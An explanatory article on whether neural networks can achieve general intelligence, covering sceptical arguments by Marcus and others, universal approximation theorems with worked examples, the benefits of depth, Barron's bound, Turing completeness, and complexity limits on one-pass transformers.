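# Can neural networks produce general intelligence? Universal approximation, its limits, and brittleness against determined opponents

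## What is the sceptical claim, and what is a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers, whose numerical settings come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Neural networks underlie nearly all the prominent artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026, including chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest Go programs. Researchers have long disputed whether they can also produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of settings, including unfamiliar ones. Sceptics argue first that neural networks are not universal enough to represent or learn everything intelligence requires. They also argue that learned systems break when people work hard to break them, which a generally intelligent system supposedly would not.

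That wording of general intelligence follows the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what dozens of existing definitions had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition allows for degrees and doesn't mention humans. Other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use different standards. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work and Google DeepMind's definition to most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and grades systems on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The choice of definition can decide whether a system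 counts as generally intelligent. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, the two sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that was general intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

### How a network computes and learns

A function assigns an output to every input. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses and the output is a score for each of the ten digits. Each unit in the network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear step called an activation function. The standard example is ReLU, which returns max(0, x), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer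 are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

Two ReLU units are enough to illustrate this. Unit A computes max(0, x), unit B computes max(0, x − 1), and the network outputs A − 2B.

| Input x | Unit A | Unit B | Output A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
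| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The graph is flat up to x = 0, climbs in a straight line to a peak of 1 at x = 1, and then falls in a straight line for ever.

Developers train the weights of a large network rather than setting them by hand. They start from more or less random weights, run examples through the network, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and shift each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. The backpropagation algorithm calculates, layer by layer, how the error depends on each weight.

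One training step can be worked out by hand. Suppose the desired output at x = 1.5 is 1. The network above returns 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to each output weight is twice the difference between the actual and desired outputs (0.5 − 1), multiplied by the unit's output. This gives −1.5 for unit A's weight and −0.5 for unit B's. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight changes the weights from 1 and −2 to 1.15 and −1.95. The output becomes 1.15 × 1.5 − 1.95 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the squared error drops to about 0.06. Training a large network takes a huge number of these steps, with far more weights to adjust.

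A network can do well on its training data by fitting accidents of those examples, so developers hold back other examples, the test data, and use them only to check the result. A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces writing. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer lets every position in the text draw on other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the text.

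### Four questions inside one claim

"Not universal enough" runs together three questions, and the two-unit network is small enough to show them coming apart.

Expressivity concerns whether a network can represent the needed function at all. The shape in the table takes two ReLU units to produce, because it bends twice and a single unit's graph bends only once. The universal approximation theorems show that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

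Learnability, or whether training can find the right weights, is a separate matter. Suppose training starts with biases so low that both units return zero on every example. A small change to any weight then does not change the output, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The network stays stuck even though suitable weights exist.

Generalisation is performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Suppose the true function is a bump that falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there, and all the training examples lie between 0 and 2. The two-unit network fits every example exactly and would also pass any test drawn from the same range. But at x = 3 it outputs −1, when the right answer is 0. A difference between the inputs in training and those in use is called a distribution shift.

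The argument from brittleness also concerns robustness, meaning performance when an opponent picks the inputs. Someone who benefits from this network's mistakes will always send it inputs like x = 3 or x = 300, so its perfect record between 0 and 2 doesn't help. With image classifiers, the opponent may not even have to go that far, since a change too slight for a person to notice can be enough to cause a mistake.

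An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. Few published sceptics rest their case on expressivity. Bui (2025) comes close in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, calling networks "static function approximators" that cannot yield general intelligence at any scale. Even so, Bui's objection to the approximation theorem is that it addresses the wrong level of abstraction. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machine general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because living things and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data cannot capture, but they grant that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck".

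### Marcus's appraisal of 2018

The best-known statement of the sceptical case is *Deep Learning*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018). A network is "deep" if it has many layers. Marcus also conceded that, with infinite data, deep networks could represent any finite deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs, and that with infinite computing power as well, there might be little need for any other technique. His ten concerns were about what happens in practice, when data are limited. Among other things, he found that deep learning needs a great many examples, transfers skills poorly to new tasks, is opaque, cannot tell causes from correlations, and is easy to fool.

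Marcus traced many of these problems to one cause, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some that were not in the training data. They failed every time on odd numbers, returning 14 for 15, for example. Adding more units and layers did not help.

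The gradient calculation above explains why. The slope for each weight has that weight's input as a factor. Every even number ends in a binary 0, so the input for the last digit was always zero, its weights never changed, and the output for that digit learned only to stay off. The networks had enough expressivity, since weights that copy all the digits exist. But "copy everything" and "copy everything except the last digit, which is 0" fit the training data equally well, and the networks' inductive bias, their tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit over others, favoured the wrong one. A person would guess the copying rule at once. That is a real difference, although people have a lifetime of other puzzles to draw on.

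Marcus also cited more recent evidence for this view. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Across sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage of text, mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted a distracting sentence. Marcus concluded that deep learning had no general solution to the problem of generalising beyond the training data. He wanted to combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit rules and variables, rather than abandon it. A rule such as *f = ma* works for any values, including ones nobody has tried before.

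All of this is a historical account of the networks of early 2018. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but added that the model could not have managed it without months of guidance from Alpöge and that general intelligence has not arrived.

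Marcus's position has also narrowed. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the idea that scaling is all you need. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he criticises *pure* language models and says that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods to their products. If the sceptical claim is about networks alone, a language model that runs programs and sends its proofs to a conventional proof checker does not refute it. But the same system counts heavily against the claim if it is about what engineers can build with a network at the centre. Much of the present disagreement depends on which claim a person has in mind.

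### "The AI Race"

In *The AI Race* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024), Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist in Paris, blames the architecture more directly. He expects a general intelligence to be adaptable and creative, and to have common sense and a long-term memory of problems it has already met. He argues that neural networks are a poor basis for one, for several reasons.

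He starts from the premise that a network's input and output layers are fixed. It can accept only the format it was designed for, and changing the format means training it again. He cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat top players but at first could play only one of the game's three factions, on maps it knew. Human beginners switch maps easily. The example is fair for game programs, but a fixed format need not mean a narrow set of tasks. A language model accepts only sequences of text fragments, and a person can write a legal question, a chess position or a computer program as such a sequence.

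Sublime also objects that gradient descent needs an objective, a differentiable measure of error, which is hard to write down when the best answer is unknown. A counterexample in his own survey is AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without human games to show it which moves were best. He also argues that gradient-based learning can't accommodate hard rules. This is close to Marcus's objection and, like it, doesn't rule out hybrid systems.

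The article's most ambitious argument is that training must run into diminishing returns. Sublime defines a quantity L that is positive when a trained system handles more of the problem space than its examples covered, zero when it handles only what they covered, and negative when it handles less. For a fixed architecture and a fixed problem, he takes L to approach zero as the number of examples grows, and concludes that repeated rounds of self-training must level off. He lists this limit as a known property of L and does not derive it. Even if the limit holds, it does not determine how well the system performs when it levels off. L would also reach zero if the examples came to cover the whole problem space, with nothing left to generalise to. The argument also assumes a fixed architecture, but developers change the architecture from one generation of systems to the next.

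### The brain as a general learner

The usual reply to all of these arguments is that a general intelligence made of neurons already exists. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a detailed version. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has much the same structure throughout, which suggests that one learning procedure operates everywhere. In an experiment from 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that region developed the features of visual cortex and began to process vision. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in "visual" cortex. The human brain also has around 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one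 by one, so learning has to supply most of the detail. Cannell infers that a simple architecture combined with a general learning rule is a path to artificial general intelligence, and perhaps the only viable one.

The rival view, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, is that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces or choosing mates. Cortical areas have the same locations and functions from one brain to the next, which supports this view. Marcus leans somewhat towards it. He cites his own finding that seven-month-old infants learn an abstract, language-like rule from two minutes of examples, and suggests looking to innate machinery for ideas.

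The ferret results are inconclusive, because the rewired cortex saw less well than normal visual cortex, and substituting one sense for another reveals little about how much of language or reasoning is innate. But both camps agree that human intelligence runs on a network of neurons, which makes it hard to maintain that no network of any kind could be generally intelligent. Artificial networks differ from the brain, however. Their units are much simpler than biological neurons, the brain's starting design evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and Cannell himself reported little consensus on how the brain does anything equivalent to backpropagation. The brain is therefore evidence mostly about what networks can represent, and gives much weaker grounds for expecting gradient descent, on the data people can collect, to produce general intelligence.

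## What do the universal approximation theorems prove?

For artificial networks, mathematicians settled the most general question about representation between 1989 and 1993. Their universal approximation theorems concern feedforward networks, in which numbers pass from input to output without looping back. Most of the theorems need only one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. A network of this kind with N units computes

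G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

where x is a list of d input numbers, σ is the activation function, w₁·x + b₁ is the first unit's weighted sum with its bias, and a₁ is the weight on that unit's output.

In its standard form, the theorem applies when σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f on a compact domain and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network G with finitely many units such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the domain.

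A compact domain is a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output. So for any continuous function on a compact domain and any margin of error, some network stays within that margin of the function at every point, not just on average. The network depends on the function and the margin. A tighter margin may need a bigger network, and no fixed number of units is enough for every function.

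### Who proved what

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for continuous sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. He put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. His proof starts by supposing that one-layer networks cannot get close to some continuous function. Standard results in analysis then imply that some nonzero arrangement of positive and negative charge over the domain makes every possible unit average to exactly zero when weighted by the charge. A sigmoidal unit with very large weights is nearly a switch, off on one side of a flat boundary and on at the other. The charge would therefore have to cancel out on both sides of every flat boundary. Only a charge of zero everywhere can do that, which contradicts the supposition. The proof shows that a suitable network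 exists but not how to construct it.

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White reached the same conclusion in the same year for all "squashing" functions, which are sigmoidal functions that never decrease. Ken-ichi Funahashi published a third proof, also in 1989, and the three used quite different techniques, according to Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, then showed that the activation function doesn't need to be S-shaped. It can be any continuous, bounded function that isn't constant. He attributed the networks' ability to approximate functions to their layered architecture rather than to "the specific choice of the activation function".

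ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's result doesn't cover it directly. (Two ReLU units can form a bounded ramp, since max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.) Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. For example, if σ(z) = z², every unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and a sum of quadratics is still quadratic, so no number of units can get arbitrarily close to x³. Leshno and colleagues also pointed out that the biases matter. With a sine activation and no biases, every function the network can compute satisfies G(−x) = −G(x), so it can't approximate the cosine.

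The ban on polynomials applies only to a single layer. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) showed that when networks can have any depth, a family of them is universal if and only if it contains a nonlinearity that is not affine, meaning not just a weighted sum plus a constant. Squaring qualifies because a second layer of squares produces fourth powers and a third layer produces eighth powers. The result also covers attention, the operation that lets positions in a transformer use information from one another. It requires the nonlinearities to be "tame", a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation, such as a sine wave along the whole number line. It does not automatically extend to convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, because they have to reuse the same weights across the image.

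The correct label for a classifier jumps from one category to another at a boundary, but these networks have continuous outputs. Cybenko proved that a network can still match any such labelling outside a set of inputs whose volume is as small as one likes, though his theorem doesn't specify where that set lies. If there is a gap between the categories, some network classifies every point correctly. So a lack of expressivity does not force classifiers to have weak spots that an opponent could exploit, at least where the categories don't touch.

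### Building the approximation from hinges

With ReLU units and a single input, one can prove the theorem by drawing a graph. The unit max(0, x − t) is zero up to the point t and then rises with slope 1, so adding c times this unit to a function changes nothing to the left of t and adds c to the slope on the right. Joining n + 1 evenly spaced points on the graph of a continuous function from 0 to 1 with straight lines gives an approximation that a network can reproduce exactly. A constant sets the starting height, one unit sets the slope of the first piece, and each of the other n − 1 units changes the slope at one of the points in between. Because the interval is closed and bounded, a continuous function varies as little as one likes within each piece if the pieces are short enough, so adding pieces brings the error below any tolerance.

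Take the function x². The straight line that joins the points of its graph at a and a + h has slope 2a + h. With h = 1/n, the first slope is 1/n and every bend adds 2/n, so the network is

G(x) = (1/n)·max(0, x) + (2/n)·[max(0, x − 1/n) + max(0, x − 2/n) + … + max(0, x − (n − 1)/n)]

Between a and a + h, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x). That gap is widest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, or 1/(4n²).

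| Pieces and units (n) | Maximum error, 1/(4n²) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.000025 |

Ten times as many units make the error a hundred times smaller. The weights here come from a formula, not from training. The theorem does not cover inputs beyond x = 1.

Leshno and colleagues reduced the case of several inputs to this one. On a compact domain, every continuous function of d variables is close to a sum of functions that each vary in only one direction, and hinges can handle each of those. Multiplication is a neat example, because

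xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The first square depends only on x + y and the second only on x − y. When x and y are between 0 and 1, ten hinges per square are enough to keep the error in the product within 0.0025.

In 1957, before the universal approximation theorems, Andrey Kolmogorov built on work with Vladimir Arnold to prove that any continuous function of d variables on the unit cube can be written *exactly*, using only addition and continuous functions of one variable. The formula has 2d + 1 outer functions, each applied to a sum of d inner ones. But the outer functions depend on the target function, and the inner ones are generally not smooth, so the formula is not a network with one fixed activation function. A recent architecture, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, trains the one-variable functions instead of fixing them. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that nobody has yet established whether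 it needs fewer parameters than an ordinary network.

### The cost in units

The theorem's practical usefulness depends on N, which it does not specify. For general functions, N can be enormous. Suppose a function is Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. The obvious way to keep the error below ε is to cut the domain into cells of width about ε and store one value for each. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this construction "essentially a lookup table". One input requires 1/ε cells, two require 1/ε², and d inputs require on the order of ε^(−d). With a tolerance of 0.1, ten inputs require 10¹⁰ (ten billion) cells, and a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, requires 10⁷⁸⁴. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

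The curse of dimensionality affects any method of describing arbitrary continuous functions, not just neural networks. As Zhao notes, a function that is merely continuous can vary independently in each small region. It might have a bump in one cell and none in the next, with no pattern to exploit, so the amount of information needed to describe it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Very deep networks can store more of that information in each weight, which makes the exponent smaller but still proportional to d.

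The standard count is lower for smooth functions. If a function has s well-behaved derivatives, the count falls to about ε^(−d/s). For ten inputs, two derivatives and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 100,000 instead of ten billion. Smoothness is also why the error for x² shrank with the square of n. But the constants in such bounds can grow exponentially with d, and nobody expects the function from photographs to their captions to have hundreds of well-behaved derivatives. For networks of practical size to succeed on problems with many inputs, the functions involved must have some other kind of structure.

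### Barron's bound

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron identified one such structure. A wide range of functions are sums of waves that differ in direction and frequency. Write |f̂(ω)| for the strength of the wave with frequency ω, where ω is a list of d numbers whose length ‖ω‖ tells how fast the wave oscillates. Barron's condition is that the quantity

C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, so that fast waves contribute little in total. On a ball of radius r, a network with a single hidden layer of about m sigmoidal units can then achieve a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/m. The dimension d does not appear in the rate. Doubling the number of units halves the bound, whether the function has two inputs or two thousand.

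This works for the same reason opinion polls do. Barron's condition lets us write the function as an average over infinitely many units. If we draw m of those units at random and average them, the expected squared error is the variance of a single draw divided by m. Similarly, a poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. At least one possible sample must have an error no larger than the expected error, so some network with m units is at least that accurate.

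For example, Zhao calculates that C for the bell-shaped function exp(−π‖x‖²) grows no faster than the square root of the dimension, and is at most about 7.9 for ten inputs. On a ball of radius 1, Barron's bound then guarantees a typical error of 0.1 with about 25,000 units. A grid fine enough for a function this steep would have more than ten billion cells. The comparison slightly favors Barron's method, because the bound limits the average error, while the grid limits the error at every point.

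The number of inputs can still affect the bound through C, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs for some families of functions. For many continuous functions, C is infinite. A wave that oscillates q times as fast has a C q times as large, so the bound requires q² times as many units for the same error. Barron's bound therefore depends on how quickly the function oscillates rather than directly on how many inputs it has. Nobody knows how to calculate C for a task such as answering questions in English.

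### What depth adds

Stacking layers can also reduce the number of units a network needs. Take the tent-shaped function T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which uses two ReLU units. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, studied feeding the output of T into another copy of T. As x goes from 0 to 1, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the second copy traces the full tent twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks.

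| Layers of two units | Units in total | Straight pieces between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

In a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, and so at most one linear piece. Adding layers generally multiplies the number of pieces, so a one-layer network needs about a million units to match what 40 units do in 20 layers.

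Allowing approximation doesn't remove the shallow network's disadvantage. Telgarsky labelled 2^k evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1 and asked how many a network could classify correctly. The deep network gets all of them right. For k = 20, his bound implies that a network with one hidden layer of 65,536 units gets at least a sixth of the points wrong, because its output has too few bends to match the alternating labels.

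A sawtooth with half a million teeth is an odd thing to want, but it has a practical use. Write T²(x) for T(T(x)), and so on. Then

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T²(x)/4² − … − T^k(x)/4^k

and the right-hand side is exactly the line graph with 2^k equal pieces from the hinge construction. Each layer needs a third unit to carry the running total. Ten layers of three units therefore approximate x² with 1,024 pieces and an error of about 0.00000024, where the hinge construction in a single layer uses 1,024 units. Multiplication, which takes two squares, gets cheaper in the same way.

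Depth also helps when a function is built from simpler ones. According to *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), deep networks whose wiring follows this compositional structure need far fewer parameters than shallow ones for the same accuracy. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, using seven functions of two variables each. At a tolerance of 0.1, storing each of the seven on a grid takes about 100 cells, or 700 in all, before allowing for errors that build up from level to level. A single grid over all eight inputs would take 100 million.

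Depth can even replace width almost entirely. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a proof that ReLU networks with d inputs are universal with d + 1 units per layer if they can be as deep as necessary, and that d units per layer are not enough.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary problems. Telgarsky considered it a weakness that his result covers only a special, countable family of functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar say it is unclear how far the known separations between deep and shallow networks are fundamental and how far they are artefacts of the chosen examples. The sawtooth is also an extreme case because, with 20 layers, changing the input by one part in a million can swing the output from 0 to 1.

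### Turning circuits into networks

Smoothness, wave content and tree structure are indirect measures of how hard a function is. Kratsios and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the size of the smallest recipe for computing the function. They compare the square root with a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle. The two are equally rough by the standard measure, so the classical theory gives an estimate of about ε^(−2) units for either. But a pocket calculator can compute a square root, and their method needs only about 1/ε units for it.

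Their recipes are circuits, which are fixed arrangements of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and maxima, with results passed forward from one operation to the next. The proof replaces each operation with a small network that imitates it and keeps the wiring the same. A ReLU unit gives the larger of two numbers exactly, because max(x, y) = x + max(0, y − x), and the formula above turns multiplication into two squares. The theorem assumes that at least one nonlinearity is not made of straight pieces, and it also covers operations such as roots and, under extra conditions, division. If the circuit computes a function to within ε, the network computes it to within 2ε, with explicit limits on its depth, width and number of weights that depend on the circuit's size.

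Finding the shortest routes in a road network shows how much this can matter. Ten towns have 45 pairs, so the input is a list of 45 road lengths, and a grid with steps of 0.1 over these inputs has 10⁴⁵ cells. But the textbook method, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, takes each town in turn and checks whether going through it shortens any journey. That requires on the order of 10³ steps of adding and comparing, and a handful of units can perform each one. For any fixed number of towns, Kratsios and colleagues obtain a network whose size grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, apart from slower-growing factors.

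Efficient circuits can thus be converted into reasonably efficient networks, though the overhead depends on the operations the circuit uses. It is small for additions and multiplications, but for some other sets of operations the general bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. The bounds also treat weights as exact real numbers and ignore how many digits each weight needs, how much rounding errors matter and how long training would take. A circuit also performs a number of steps fixed in advance, unlike a computer program, which can run for as long as a problem requires.

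### What follows for the sceptical argument

Universality can't explain why neural networks succeed, because methods that have never produced a chatbot are universal too. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded interval. A lookup table with enough entries can do the same, and Cybenko noted that sums of sines and cosines can too, on a compact domain. Kratsios and colleagues argue that nearly all rival network designs are universal, so approximation power is a baseline, and they advise comparing designs by other properties, such as inductive bias, stability and how well training works.

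But the theorems also refute the claim that networks are "not universal enough", if the claim is about continuous functions on bounded domains. Intelligence might require discontinuous functions, but this matters little for digital inputs of a fixed size, such as photographs from a given camera, because only finitely many such inputs are possible. Any assignment of outputs to a finite set of inputs extends to a continuous function, which some network can approximate as closely as one likes. Marcus conceded this in 2018.

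A more careful sceptic would say that the necessary network might be impossibly large, which is correct for an arbitrary function. However, the result about circuits implies that if a circuit of manageable size can do what intelligence requires within a fixed number of steps, so can a network of manageable size, subject to the reservations about overhead and precision. If no such circuit exists, conventional computers cannot do it in that number of steps either, so the objection applies to computation in general. Anyone who thinks the brain works like a large circuit has reason to doubt the objection in that form.

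The serious objections therefore concern what the theorems leave out. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, lists three omitted questions: how many units a given accuracy requires, whether the network can learn the function, and whether it will generalise. Barron's bound and the circuit theorem partly answer the first question for functions whose structure is known.

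Universality can even be a handicap on new inputs. For any set of training examples, a universal family contains networks that fit all of them as closely as one likes but give practically any output on inputs in between. Something other than expressivity has to favour the right network, and nothing did in Marcus's number-copying experiment. The theorems also don't cover inputs outside the bounded domain, or tasks in which the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

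## Can a neural network carry out any computation?

The approximation theorems cover inputs of a fixed size, such as the 45 road lengths between ten towns. An eleventh town raises the number of roads to 55, so the network needs a new input layer and new weights. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm works unchanged but takes more steps. Similarly, a child who has learned to add column by column can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that can handle inputs of unlimited size, so a theorem about fixed-size inputs can't settle whether a network can run one.

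The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, given enough time and memory. No physical computer is strictly Turing complete, because its memory is finite. Even a Turing-complete system cannot solve every problem, since Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

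### Networks that can imitate any computer

A recurrent neural network feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs at the next step, so it can run for as long as a problem requires. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that these networks are Turing complete, and that 886 units with fixed weights are enough to run any program.

The unlimited memory is in the numbers the units hold. A single number q can store a stack of bits, a pile in which only the top bit is accessible. The network adds a 0 to the stack by replacing q with q/4 + 1/4, and adds a 1 by replacing q with q/4 + 3/4. Starting from an empty stack (q = 0), adding a 1 gives 3/4, and then adding a 0 gives 7/16. A value below 1/2 means the top bit is 0, and a value of at least 3/4 means it is 1. To remove the 0, the network computes 4q − 1, which brings back 3/4. Two stacks make a tape, one holding the cells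 to the left of the head and the other holding the rest.

But each stored bit adds two binary digits to q. A thousand bits of tape require two thousand digits, while real networks usually use 32 or fewer for each number. The theorem therefore assumes unbounded precision.

Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are also Turing complete, as long as they can produce any number of intermediate outputs and read them back. Their proof assumed unbounded precision, but more recent proofs need much less. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) cites a 2026 proof that covers softmax attention, which real models use, with precision that grows only logarithmically.

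Another way to get unlimited memory is to put it outside the network. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected a Google language model, Flan-U-PaLM, to a memory that it could read from and write to. With the right prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combination exactly simulated a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The model had to apply a short table of rules without mistakes, which an ordinary lookup table could also do. So Turing completeness, like universal approximation, is a property that many unintelligent systems have.

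### The limit on answering in one pass

A transformer answers in one pass if its answer is the first thing it writes after reading the question. Its number of layers then fixes how many operations it can carry out in sequence, however long the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if its precision is what they call realistic, meaning that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. That is about enough bits to number the positions in the text. For example, 11 bits can number the 2,048 positions that GPT-3 could read.

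TC⁰ is a class of yes-or-no questions about strings of bits. A question belongs to it if there is a family of circuits, one for each input length, that answers it under these conditions:

- Every gate is a threshold gate, which checks whether at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
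- The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, is the same for every input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also require the family to be uniform, which means that one simple procedure generates all the circuits. Without that condition, a circuit could have answers built in that no algorithm could find.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Attention has to average numbers from across the text, which threshold gates can do at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. More precision doesn't help much, since David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of bits per value never grows, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates and provably cannot take a majority vote among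 n bits.

TC⁰ still includes many problems, such as multiplying a long list of large whole numbers. It is harder to prove that a problem is outside TC⁰, and most of the limits researchers quote depend on unproved conjectures, as the table shows. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. P contains the problems it can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and whose gates have at most two inputs.

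| Task | A one-pass transformer cannot do it in general if |
|---|---|
| Tracking five objects through any number of swaps | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a path joins two points in a network | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| Deciding whether a set of simple if–then rules is consistent | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether any logical formula can be true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | (proved without a conjecture) |

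Each class in the right-hand column contains the ones above it, so if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the other inequalities also hold. Researchers widely believe that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed even TC⁰ = P as an open possibility. The limit on computing the permanent doesn't depend on an unproven inequality. The permanent is a sum over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix, and Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the most strictly uniform TC⁰ circuits can't compute it. Chiang's theorem places transformers within that strict version of TC⁰, so they can't compute it either.

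Some caution about the conjectures is sensible because the field is changing quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. But the two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve. P ≠ NP was still unproved.

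### Five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under cup C, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A | 2 |

There are only 120 possible arrangements, so remembering the current one takes seven bits. The task is difficult because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the first cup to position 3, but reversing the order moves it to position 2. Tracking a light switch is easier because counting the flips is enough to tell whether it is on, and threshold gates can count at a fixed depth.

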